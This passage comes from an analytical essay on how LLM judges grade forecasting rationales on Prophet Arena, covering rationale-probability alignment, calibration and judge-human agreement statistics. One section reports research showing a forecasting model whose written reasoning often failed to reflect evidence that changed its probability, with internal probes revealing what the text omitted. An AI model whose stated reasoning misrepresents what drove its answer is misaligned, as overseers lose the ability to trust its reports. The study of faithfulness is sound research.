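The study of human rationales offers better evidence than one match on whether a forecast should fit its explanation. One of the sixty patterns, "Forecast and Rationale Align", requires that the outcome the rationale treats as most likely has the highest probability, and that the uncertainty expressed in words matches the size of the number. "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" applies when either condition fails. A third relevant pattern, "Simplification Bias", applies when a forecaster oversimplifies a complex situation, which is close to the opposite of good synthesis.

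Karvetski and colleagues estimated how much weight each pattern should have in predicting accuracy, given all the others:

| Pattern | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Simplification Bias | −0.005 | −0.036 |

The two columns use different measures of accuracy, so weights can be compared only within a column. Alignment had the largest positive weight in both. Other things being equal, a forecast whose alignment score was one standard deviation higher had a predicted Brier score about 0.023 better, relative to other recent forecasts on the same question. Simplification had the most negative weight for forecasters over a season, followed by misalignment. All three associations had the same direction in a separate regression that included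 the length of the rationale, so simplification does not just measure brevity.

These results support grading alignment, but with a much looser test than the one in Prophet Arena's rubric. Both football rationales would pass this looser test, since each favours Real Madrid and gives them the highest probability. So would a rationale that said "there is no chance of this happening before the deadline" with a forecast of 1%. Nearly all of the human rationales showed some alignment, so the pattern is probably most useful for identifying the minority that fit their probabilities poorly. The results are not evidence that forecasters who derive their probabilities from numerical weights are more accurate.

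Some of the poor fits may be simple mistakes. A forecaster who means 10% but enters 90% will have a rationale that doesn't match the forecast and, usually, a bad Brier score. Karvetski and colleagues had a separate pattern for errors like this, but it was too rare to analyse. If mistakes explain part of the result, checking alignment is a good way to catch them, but catching them reveals little about how well people reason.

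The associations also come from human forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasters may have settled on a number first and then written a rationale to justify it. The same concern applies to language models, but researchers can test it more directly in them.

### Whether the text produced the number

Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. Prophet Arena's default format puts the rationale before the probabilities, so the rationale could influence the forecast. But the model has also read the sources and prices by then, and a reasoning model has usually worked through the question, and may have arrived at a number, before it begins the rationale.

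Yang and colleagues' grading procedure provides some evidence on whether writing out the steps improves a model's thinking. To get reasoning detailed enough to grade, they used a scaffolding prompt, which makes the model set out its reasoning step by step. They then compared the resulting forecasts with those from the default prompt. If writing out the steps helps, the forecasts made with the scaffolding prompt should have better Brier scores.

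Scaffolding hardly changed how well the models predicted. Across twelve model configurations from 2024 and 2025, the differences ranged from −0.0186 for Grok 4 to +0.0138 for Llama 4 Scout, where a negative number means scaffolding helped. Six configurations did slightly better with scaffolding and six slightly worse, and the average difference was less than 0.001. Yang and colleagues conclude that the prompt mainly produces a structured summary and does not make the models better at predicting.

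This reading is reasonable, but similar Brier scores do not guarantee similar forecasts. A model could change many of its probabilities and gain on some events what it loses on others, so comparing the probabilities directly would be a better test. A structured summary can also be accurate even if writing it doesn't improve the forecasts, because the model may always consider injuries and form before forecasting, whether or not it writes them down.

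Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness by changing the evidence given to two versions of Eternis-Forecaster, a language model trained for forecasting. The model answers open-ended questions, such as where a court hearing will take place, and states how likely its answer is to be correct. Its prompt usually includes several news articles.

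The researchers removed one article at a time and compared the model's forecasts and reasoning with and without it. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability changed by more than five percentage points. Faithful reasoning should usually have changed too. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does when the model answers the same prompt again. Across all cases, the size of the change in the forecast correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the reasoning (0.22).

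The 23% is a rough figure. Sarfati and colleagues measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and strings of characters, which could miss a small but important edit. They also averaged each forecast over just three runs, so some of the apparent changes in probability may be chance. Even so, these cases are a problem for the mapping score. When nearly the same reasoning accompanies two noticeably different probabilities, the reasoning can't be enough to derive either of them. Yet a judge would see only one version, and in either one the probability might look well aligned with the reasoning.

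The model was more open about evidence that the researchers added. They gave it one misleading article on each of 489 questions. It followed the article and mentioned it on 81% of the questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. On most of the others, it mentioned the article but resisted it. These rates are not directly comparable with the 23%, and mentioning an article is a low standard because a mention does not show how much weight the model gave the article.

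Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct. When the evidence changed, shifts in the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.57 with shifts in the stated probability, a much closer match than changes in the reasoning gave. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. The model's activations therefore carried information about the effect of the missing article that the written reasoning did not show.

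In another experiment, they gave the larger version of the model an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer immediately. On 67% of test questions, this immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. Its confidence was also nearly the same either way, with a correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning improved accuracy by just 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time.

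So for most questions, the reasoning didn't determine the answer, but it may still be faithful. The model may have weighed the articles while reading them and described that process afterwards, just as a chess player may see a good move at once and then explain correctly why it is good. The removal experiment is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness because the forecast changed in response to something the reasoning didn't reflect. Both experiments used fairly small models trained specifically for forecasting, and it is unclear how far the results apply to larger ones.

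### Why a good match does not establish faithfulness

A judge that gives high grades for alignment between reasoning and output may only be responding to fluent, sensible text, as judges sometimes do. One way to test this is to show the judge reasoning traces paired with outputs from different cases. If mismatched pairs score as well as matched ones, the grade does not measure alignment.

Suppose a judge gave matched pairs an average of 3.5 out of 5 and mismatched pairs 2.5. The gap would show that the judge often detects when a trace belongs to another forecast. But reasoning that isn't about the forecast in question would still average 2.5, so a 3 from this judge would mean much less than it appears to.

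Researchers could easily run this control on Prophet Arena by attaching Gemini's rationale for the football match to GPT-4o's probabilities and checking whether the mapping score falls. This mismatch would be hard for a judge to catch because both forecasts favour the same team. It would be much easier to catch if the probabilities favoured Al Hilal instead. A judge might pass only the easier version, so researchers should report which one they used.

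However, even a judge that detected every mismatch could not establish faithfulness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeOmni-o1*, describe a system that forecasts quantities such as electricity demand from past measurements and a description of an event. To train it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, write reasoning traces that led to good forecasts. They gave Claude the past measurements, the event and the actual future values, and told it not to cite any specific future value. Two people reviewed a sample of the traces for factual errors and for contradictions with the data, the context or the answer. On average, 97.7% of the forecasting traces passed.

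These traces fit their outcomes well because the writer already knew the outcomes. That may be fine for training data, but none of the traces records how anyone made a forecast. A reviewer who looks only for contradictions cannot notice this, and neither can an LLM judge.

The underlying problem is that the judge sees a rationale r and a probability p, and its grade depends only on them:

$$\text{grade} = J(r, p)$$

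The judge can't grade whether a rationale is faithful, because it doesn't see how the model arrived at its rationale and probability. The model might have reasoned its way to 70%, settled on 70% immediately and then looked for reasons, or copied the market price and written a plausible story around it. If the rationale and probability are the same in each case, the judge has no basis for grading them differently.

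A low grade doesn't show that reasoning is unfaithful either. A model that writes "I had no clear method and 70% felt right" may be describing its process accurately, but it would earn a 1 for mapping. A model that copies the market price and reports doing so would also be faithful, and it could earn a 5 because its forecast follows exactly from its stated reasoning, even though it has done almost no synthesis.

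Testing faithfulness requires changing the evidence or the reasoning and checking how the forecast responds. Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence, but researchers could also change the reasoning. In Prophet Arena's format, for example, they could stop GPT-4o after its rationale, replace the sentence about Mbappé's possible absence with a statement that he is fit, and let the model continue to its probabilities. If the chance of a draw stays at 20%, the original sentence probably had little effect on it. For a reasoning model, they would also have to edit the reasoning that comes before the rationale, since the probabilities may have been determined there.

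## Grading how a forecast handles uncertainty

The remaining score in Prophet Arena's rubric covers what a forecaster does about the things it doesn't know. The judge's prompt calls this dimension "Uncertainties / Counterpoints". Its anchors, shortened here, are:

| Score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 5 | Explores several specific uncertainties in depth, with "quantified impact on probabilities" and an account of how they interact |
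| 4 | Covers relevant uncertainties in reasonable depth, but stays somewhat near the surface or leaves part of their effect unquantified |
| 3 | Acknowledges uncertainty, but in a generic or superficial way |
| 2 | Makes vague statements without substance |
| 1 | Shows no meaningful recognition of uncertainty, or argues only one side |

The name joins two habits that don't always go together. A forecaster can consider good arguments on both sides and still be sure of the answer, or it can know of no argument against the outcome it favours and still be very unsure because it has little information. The judge has to score both kinds of forecaster on the same scale.

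Each step up the scale also requires more discussion of uncertainty, even for events that involve little of it. Under these anchors, the score doesn't depend on whether the forecast ends up with the right amount of uncertainty.

### Naming, adjusting and being calibrated

A forecaster who handles uncertainty well names what could change the outcome, adjusts the probability to reflect it, and is calibrated over many forecasts. A judge reading a single rationale can fully see only the first of these.

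Forecasts of the match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal show why the adjustment is harder to see. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both mentioned Real Madrid's lineup problems and new tactics, but neither put a number on their effect. Both therefore deserve about a 3 for uncertainty, even though one forecast was slightly below the market price and the other was well above it.

A figure for the adjustment would help, but experiments by Sarfati and colleagues showed that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what influenced a forecast. A sentence about Kylian Mbappé's fever may not have affected the 70% forecast that follows it.

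A single forecast isn't enough to judge calibration. Real Madrid's draw doesn't show whether the 70% forecast was well calibrated, and a win wouldn't have either.

### Uncertainty scores beside calibration

If models that discuss uncertainty well are also better calibrated, higher uncertainty scores should go with lower ECE. For the five 2025 models that Yang and colleagues highlight, the figures are:

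| Model | Uncertainty score | ECE, all 1,367 events | ECE, 100-event sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 3.94 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.75 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.74 | 0.067 | 0.036 |
| Grok 4 | 3.66 | 0.043 | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.87 | 0.060 | 0.153 |

On the full dataset, the uncertainty score and calibration error are barely related. Gemini 2.5 Flash has almost the same uncertainty score as Claude Sonnet 4, but its calibration error is about 60% larger. Among all eleven configurations that the judge graded, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest uncertainty score (3.95) and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, but their calibration errors are nearly equal, at 0.061 and 0.060.

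Across the eleven models, the correlation between uncertainty score and ECE is about −0.56, which is in the expected direction. But most of this correlation comes from the three lowest scorers, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. Among the other eight, it is only about −0.12.

The 100-event sample is a fairer comparison because the judge graded reasoning about those same events. On this sample, the two orders match except that Claude and Gemini are swapped, and their uncertainty scores differ by only 0.01. When Yang and colleagues also tried a more concise forecasting prompt on the sample, the two orders matched exactly.

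This support is weaker than it looks. The models' *source* scores, which aren't meant to measure uncertainty, put them in exactly the same order as their ECE on the sample, with no change to the prompt. This is probably because stronger models do better on most things. Five models are too few to distinguish that explanation from a specific link between discussing uncertainty and being calibrated.

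ECE is also noisy on so few events. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 independent forecasts, spread evenly over the ten bins that Yang and colleagues use. With ten forecasts in each bin, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 forecasts, it would still be about 0.03. The models made more than 100 forecasts, since an event can have many markets, but markets on the same event tend to be related. A gap like that between 0.036 and 0.046 could easily be due to chance. Grok 4's ECE is nearly three times as large on the sample as on the full dataset, which is another reason not to rely on the models' ranking by ECE.

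### Caution compared with the market

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the observed frequencies, but not whether they are too high or too low. If events happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 90% has the same error as one who says 70%, although the first needs more caution and the second needs less.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the models' probabilities were above or below market prices, using markets that resolved to Yes. The models had seen the prices and mostly stayed close to them, but gave lower probabilities than the market for a large majority of events. This was clearest for Llama 4 Scout, which rarely gave a probability near 100% even when traders were almost certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave slightly higher probabilities than the market for outcomes priced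 at around 50% to 60%, but it also avoided the extremes.

Llama 4 Scout also had the lowest uncertainty score of any model graded. Its rationales contained the least discussion of uncertainty, even though its probabilities were the most cautious. Someone who read only the rationales might well have recommended more caution, probably wrongly.

The finding has two problems. It leaves out the markets that resolved to No, and for a market that resolved to Yes, a higher probability always looks better in hindsight, so any caution looks like a mistake. Also, if the price is 98 cents, a forecast can be at most two points above it but can be far below it, so even random disagreement would look like caution. A better test would take every market priced at around 98 cents and compare the models' average probability with the share that resolved to Yes.

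Yang and colleagues think the news sources made the models more cautious. This remains a guess, because they compared the models with the market, not with the same models without sources.

Market prices aren't a perfect standard either, since the market baseline was less well calibrated on the full dataset than any of the five models. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, a similar exchange, and found that prices in political markets are persistently too close to 50%. A model whose forecasts are even closer to 50% would make that error worse, though the same caution would be an improvement in a market where prices are too extreme.

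Other evidence suggests that models are overconfident. Yang and colleagues asked five models for the probabilities of both Yes and No, and combined the two answers. This improved calibration for four of the five, which they interpret as a sign that models lean too far towards Yes. Models may do this and still be cautious about favourites. If a model gives the favourite for the NBA championship 60% when the right figure is 70%, and spreads the other ten points over the remaining 29 teams, its forecasts will be too low on one market and too high on the other 29.

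The results for Eternis-Forecaster, the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, are harder to explain this way. When its 8-billion-parameter version gave an answer 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% confidence it was right only 44% of the time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Lopez-Lira et al., 2026) also cites a 2025 result by Nel that frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. But the AIA Forecaster team found that its models hedged too much. Whether a model should hedge more or less seems to depend on the model and the type of question, so a scale that always rewards more discussion of uncertainty will push some models in the wrong direction.

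### Confident and hesitant language in human rationales

Karvetski and colleagues tested several patterns of confident and hesitant language among their sixty EQMs. The weights below come from the same models as the alignment weights in the previous section, and a positive weight again means greater accuracy. "Dropped" means that the pattern did not improve the model's predictions:

| Pattern | What the forecaster does | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters over a season |
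|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Confidence | States that an event "will" or "will not" happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | Dropped |
| Confirmation Bias | Gives evidence for a favoured outcome without looking for evidence for others | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Speculative Terms | Speculates using words such as "could" or "might" | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
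| Wallowing in Uncertainty | Laments that the situation is too complex to forecast accurately | Dropped | +0.011 |

"Extreme Confidence" had the most negative weight of any pattern for single forecasts. A judge can usefully check for it because people seem to miss it. Extreme confidence made almost no difference in Karvetski and colleagues' model of how human readers rated rationales.

The positive weight for "Inevitable or Impossible" is odd, then, because that pattern and "Extreme Confidence" describe very similar language. A rationale containing "there is no way they will ratify the treaty by Friday" could easily count as both. Each weight applies with the other patterns held constant, so a forecast one standard deviation higher on both would have a predicted score only 0.008 worse. Karvetski and colleagues did not predict a direction for "Inevitable or Impossible", because such language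 may reflect either justified confidence or overstatement. One untested explanation is that people call an outcome impossible when they have found a hard limit, such as a parliament that doesn't sit before the deadline, whereas "Extreme Confidence" also includes unsupported assertions.

Karvetski and colleagues expected "Wallowing in Uncertainty" to go with worse forecasting, but forecasters who did it more were slightly more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.12). The relationship stayed positive in a regression that included the length of the rationale, so better forecasters writing more doesn't fully explain the result. For single forecasts, the same regression gave a coefficient of zero. Good forecasters may be more willing to admit when a question is hard, without the admission making that particular forecast any better.

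The weights for "Speculative Terms" are negative, so hedging words do not help by themselves. This fits the rubric's low grade for vague statements. The result for "Confirmation Bias" supports the rubric's low grade for one-sided analysis.

The upper anchors have much less support. The patterns closest to a 5 are "Levels of Confidence", in which forecasters state how sure they are of each point, and "Statistical Sensitivity Analysis". Each appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, so Karvetski and colleagues couldn't analyse them. Exploring several scenarios, mentioning wildcards and weighing conflicting views were common enough to analyse, but none of the three stayed in the models at either level. Such patterns may still matter in the longer rationales that language models write.

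### When hedging makes a forecast worse

Suppose a company has announced the date of its next quarterly results, and companies like it keep such dates 97% of the time. Dave says 97% and explains that these dates rarely change. Erin lists a dispute with the auditors, a cyberattack, the sudden departure of an executive and a market crash. She takes off four percentage points for each and says 81%. If 97% is the true chance, their expected Brier scores are

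$$\text{Dave: } 0.97 \times 0.03 \approx 0.029$$

$$\text{Erin: } (0.81 - 0.97)^2 + 0.97 \times 0.03 \approx 0.055$$

Erin's expected score is nearly twice as bad as Dave's, but she would probably earn a 4 or 5 for uncertainty and he would probably earn a 2. She mistakenly counts the same risks twice, since companies kept their dates 97% of the time even though they have always faced disputes, cyberattacks and departures. Learning that this company's auditor resigned last week would be a good reason to go below 97%, because most companies in the comparison weren't in that position.

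Confident forecasts can also be well founded. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.030, the lowest of all the models on Prophet Arena. Yang and colleagues found that its predictions were almost always correct when it gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

A forecaster still has good reason to leave some room for error. Yang and colleagues compare two hypothetical forecasters. The first says only 0 or 1 and is wrong in a tiny share of cases, ε, so its Brier score is ε. The second says 2/3 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is much worse, at 1/6. Suppose a bettor's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. If she trusts the first forecaster, she stakes all her money each time, and even a tiny ε gives her an expected utility of minus infinity. If she trusts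 the second, she divides her stake whenever the forecast is 2/3 and comes out ahead on average, so she should prefer it despite its worse Brier score.

But the first forecaster needs only a small correction. If it is wrong 1% of the time, it should give probabilities of 99% and 1%. Moving to 80% and 20% would make its forecasts much less informative.

A better anchor for a 5 would require the forecaster to identify the uncertainties most likely to change this forecast, state which way and how far each would move it, and explain why the base rate or the market price doesn't already cover them. A forecaster who sees little uncertainty could still earn a 5 by giving good reasons for that view.

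One way to meet this standard is to forecast each case separately. GPT-4o might have written that Mbappé had a 40% chance of playing, and that Real Madrid had a 76% chance of winning with him and 66% without him. Then

$$0.4 \times 0.76 + 0.6 \times 0.66 = 0.70$$

The 70% already includes the uncertainty about Mbappé, so there is no reason to adjust it further. A model could still choose these figures to fit its forecast, but researchers can score each figure separately. They would soon know whether Mbappé played, and over many matches they could check whether teams given a 66% chance of winning without their striker win about 66% of the matches he misses.

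## How closely LLM judges agree with people and with each other

Claude Sonnet 4 gave all of Prophet Arena's reasoning scores. Yang and colleagues asked people to grade some of the same forecasts to check whether a careful person using the same rubric would give similar scores.

### Prophet Arena's check against human graders

The check used a random sample of 170 predictions with their reasoning traces. Human raters scored all five dimensions from 1 to 5, using the same rubric as the judge. They didn't know which model had written a trace or how the judge had scored it, so neither could sway them. The results were:

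| Dimension | Mean absolute difference between human and judge | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Evidence | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Synthesis | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Mapping | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty | 0.44 | 0.28 |

On every dimension, over 94% of the human scores were within one point of the judge's, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two were closely aligned. To make the judge more reliable, they had set its temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and included in its prompt an expert's grading of an event from outside the dataset.

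The means and variances are enough to estimate how often the two scores matched exactly. Suppose all scores are whole numbers and no pair differs by more than two points. If a is the share of synthesis scores that differ by one point and b the share that differ by two, then

$$a + 2b = 0.43 \qquad a + 4b = 0.36 + 0.43^2 \approx 0.545$$

This gives b ≈ 0.06 and a ≈ 0.31, so about 63% of the scores matched. For the five dimensions, the estimates range from 58% to 66%. (The main text of the paper gives a standard deviation of about 0.3. Whole-number scores with these means can't have one that small, so the appendix is probably right to call the figures variances.)

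Being within one point is a loose standard here, because on sources the best and worst of the eleven model configurations were only 0.74 points apart on average. A judge could be within a point of every human score and still rank the models in the wrong order.

Yang and colleagues do not report a correlation, the number of raters, or any measure of how well the raters agreed with each other. The differences they report are absolute, so they don't show whether the judge was harsher or more lenient than people.

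### What a small average difference can hide

Suppose people give 35% of a set of forecasts a 3, 60% a 4 and 5% a 5. A judge that ignores the text and always answers 4 will match people's scores on 60% of the forecasts and be one point off on the other 40%. Its mean absolute difference is 0.40, slightly lower than the 0.42 average on Prophet Arena.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that exposes this judge. It compares the observed share of matches, p_o, with the share that two graders would reach by chance, p_e, given how often each of them uses each score:

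$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judge that always gives a 4 matches people 60% of the time, which is also the rate expected by chance, so its kappa is (0.60 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.

Now suppose that people use all five scores equally often, and that a second judge also matches them 60% of the time and is otherwise one point off. The two judges compare as follows:

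| | Always says 4 | Reads varied forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 35% are 3, 60% are 4, 5% are 5 | 20% at each score from 1 to 5 |
| Exact matches | 60% | 60% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Matches expected by chance | 60% | 20% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

The second judge is clearly useful and the first is worthless, but the statistics that Yang and colleagues emphasise don't distinguish between them. This example illustrates the statistics and is not a finding about Claude Sonnet 4. Its average synthesis scores differed widely between models, so it can't have given every forecast a 4.

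The example suggests that similar differences between the judge's and people's scores can reflect closer agreement on some dimensions than on others. The mean difference is 0.43 for both sources and synthesis, but the models' average scores vary much less on sources. If the scores for single forecasts also vary less on sources, the judge probably agrees with people less well there than on synthesis.

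Kappa can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two people each read 50 traces, and each marks two of them as containing a certain error. If they mark different traces, they still agree on 46 of the 50, or 92%, but kappa is −0.04. If they mark one trace in common, kappa rises to 0.48. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), an LLM and two experts sorted 50 reasoning traces by the main heuristic each one used. The paper reports near-zero and negative kappas for this reason, in categories with at most four traces each. A negative kappa on one criterion may therefore mean little, and it helps to publish the raw counts too.

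### Agreement on the sixty reasoning patterns

Karvetski and colleagues reported kappas for their sixty patterns. They scored all the human rationales again with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and compared the results with GPT-4o's. Across all the patterns, the weighted kappa was 0.59. The weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so 0 against 2 counts four times as much as 0 against 1. Kappa was above 0.60 for "Statistical Reasoning" but below 0.20 for some other patterns.

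People agreed much less when they rated the usefulness of rationales in the ACE tournament. Among 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced both sets of scores to two categories, the models agreed 82% of the time and the people 68.6%.

These results don't establish that language models grade reasoning more consistently than people do, because the two tasks were very different. The models checked for each pattern separately and could see the forecast, whereas the people gave one overall rating without seeing it. A fair comparison would ask people to score the same sixty patterns.

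Individual raters can also be noisy while their average is dependable. The average correlation between two raters was 0.33. If their errors are independent, the reliability of an average of n raters is

$$R_n = \frac{n \times 0.33}{1 + (n-1) \times 0.33}$$

Each rationale in this analysis had about 11 ratings, which gives a reliability of about 0.84, meaning that averages from two separate groups of 11 raters should correlate at about that level. If only one person graded each trace on Prophet Arena, part of the gap between human and judge may be noise in that person's grades.

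Karvetski and colleagues also tested how much GPT-4o's scores depended on the prompt. They shuffled the patterns, changed the output format and made several other small changes. Between 82.0% and 95.3% of the scores stayed the same. However, GPT-4o found an average of only 10.7 of the sixty patterns in each rationale, so about 82% of its scores were 0. A scorer that gave only zeros would have matched the original scores about as often as the least stable prompt did. The altered prompts were probably much better than such a scorer, but we would need a kappa to know how much better.

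GPT-4o's scores changed substantially when it scored each pattern in a separate request instead of all sixty in one prompt. On a random sample of 500 rationales, only 59.6% of the new scores matched the originals. With separate requests, GPT-4o found clear evidence of "Forecaster Error", such as entering 10% instead of 90%, in 473 of the 500 rationales, and found that the forecast clearly failed to fit the rationale in 497. With the single prompt, it had found any sign of "Forecaster Error" in fewer than 1% of rationales. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that seeing related patterns together helps a model to distinguish them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores changed less, with 75.0% staying the same.

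The prompt that Yang and colleagues published also lists all its dimensions together, so a judge that graded only the match between reasoning and probability might give quite different scores. It is hard to guess whether those scores would be better or worse. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites work by Huynh and colleagues on essays and instruction following, in which LLM judges tended to agree more closely with people when they graded each criterion separately.

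*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 responses five times, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983. This rules out only one source of error, variation between runs, since a judge that gave every response a 4 would also be perfectly repeatable. Changing the prompt is a harder test of consistency than repeating it.

### Agreement depends on the question

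How well a judge can be expected to agree with people depends on how well people agree with each other. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), graders decided whether a model mainly tried to solve a maths problem or concluded that it had no solution. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used a checklist to grade written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. In *PRBench* (2025), experts marked whether answers to professional questions met each of a list of criteria. Their kappas were:

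| Study | What the graders decided | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | Whether a trace mainly tries to solve the problem | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Whether an exam answer meets a criterion | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| *PRBench* | Whether a professional answer meets a criterion | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| *Learning How to Cube* | Which heuristic a trace mainly uses | 0.37 | 0.45 to 0.48 |

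A kappa of 0.6 between judge and person would be about the same as the agreement between experts in *PRBench*, but well below that in *BLUEX v2*. Prophet Arena's anchors require a lot of interpretation, such as deciding whether each weight has a solid justification, so people may not agree on them very well. Without a figure for agreement between people, it is hard to say whether an average difference of 0.42 is good or bad.

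In *Learning How to Cube*, the judge agreed with each expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other. This can happen if the judge makes fewer random errors than the experts do. But with only 50 traces, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the gap may be due to chance.

Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared ten LLM judges with two groups of Korean lawyers, who graded model answers to 44 legal problems. The lawyers agreed strongly with each other. Gemini and GPT models agreed with the lawyers fairly well, but weaker open models agreed with them only to a limited extent. The check on Prophet Arena covers only Claude Sonnet 4, so the benchmark would need a new check if it switched to a newer judge.

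### Grading one forecast or a whole model

A judge that is unreliable on single forecasts may still rank models well, because averaging many scores shrinks random errors. On Prophet Arena, the judge's synthesis score for one forecast typically differs from the human's by about 0.74 (the square root of the 0.545 above). If these differences are random, a model's average over 100 events would be off by about 0.07, and the gap between two models' averages by about 0.10.

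GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on synthesis, which is far too much for random error to explain. Its lead on sources was 0.12 points, which random error could easily explain. A grade of 3 rather than 4 on one forecast is even weaker evidence of a real difference.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time. If Claude Sonnet 4 gives higher scores to GPT-5's way of presenting its reasoning, it may overrate GPT-5 on all 100 events, and the average will contain the full error. A validation should therefore check whether people and the judge agree on the models' average scores, as well as on individual traces. Yang and colleagues' sample may be too small for this, since 170 traces spread evenly over eleven configurations would be only about 15 each.

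In Karvetski and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's scores matched human ratings more closely for forecasters than for single rationales. They combined GPT-4o's pattern scores into one composite score and compared it with the average human rating. The correlation was 0.17 for single rationales and 0.40 for forecasters with at least ten rated rationales. In a later forecasting study with different questions and people, the corresponding correlations were 0.26 and 0.46.

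These correlations are low partly because Karvetski and colleagues built the composite to predict accuracy rather than to match human ratings. When they weighted the same patterns, along with the length of the rationale, to predict human ratings, the correlation for single rationales rose to 0.74. GPT-4o was evidently detecting much of what the raters responded to, and the low correlations mainly reflect how the composite weighted each feature.

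Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well ten LLM agents plan chemistry experiments. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored four steps of the agents' reasoning as 0, 1 or 2, and neither judge's scores for its own traces counted. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 traces, six from each agent, on two of the steps. Their scores supported the judges' grades for predicting what an experiment would show, and gave positive but less consistent support to the grades for designing an experiment that separates the competing explanations. A judge can evidently be more trustworthy on one step of reasoning than on another, even with the same traces and scale, which is a good reason to validate each dimension separately.

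### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes check a judge against other LLMs instead. Agreement between LLMs is evidence that the scores are right only if it reflects the quality of the reasoning, rather than similar habits learned from similar training data.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five LLMs and three people graded 1,182 answers. On each rubric, the average correlations between pairs of graders were:

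| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

Task quality was the most objective rubric, because graders could check whether an answer met the task's requirements. On that rubric, the correlation between judge and person was 88% of the correlation between two people. On the other two rubrics, it was only 58% and 66%, although the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. Agreement between judges therefore didn't reveal their weaker agreement with people.

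The languages and subjects may make the gap larger than it would be for forecasts in English. But Prophet Arena's rubric also mixes things that are easy to check, such as whether a stated calculation leads to 70%, with matters of judgement, such as whether an injury deserves a weight of 10%. The difference between judge and human was smallest for mapping, which fits this pattern, though mapping scores may have varied less.

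Comparing a judge with the average of several people can also make the judge look better than it is, because an average is less noisy than one person's grades. On task quality, the correlation between judge and person is 0.418, but it rises to 0.519 if each judge is compared with the average of all three people. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but neither of those two is an average. To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside and compared both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. The judges then agreed with that average slightly less than the person did on task quality, and much less on the other two rubrics.

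### Clearer rubrics can raise agreement without making it more accurate

When judges disagree, a natural response is to clarify the rubric. For example, Prophet Arena's anchors for scoring sources rank "articles" below news, and defining "articles" would probably make judges more consistent.

Han and Kim tested this approach with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split each rubric into clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones on which the judges disagreed most. They used no human grades to choose or rewrite the clauses. As a control, they had the same model rewrite an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random.

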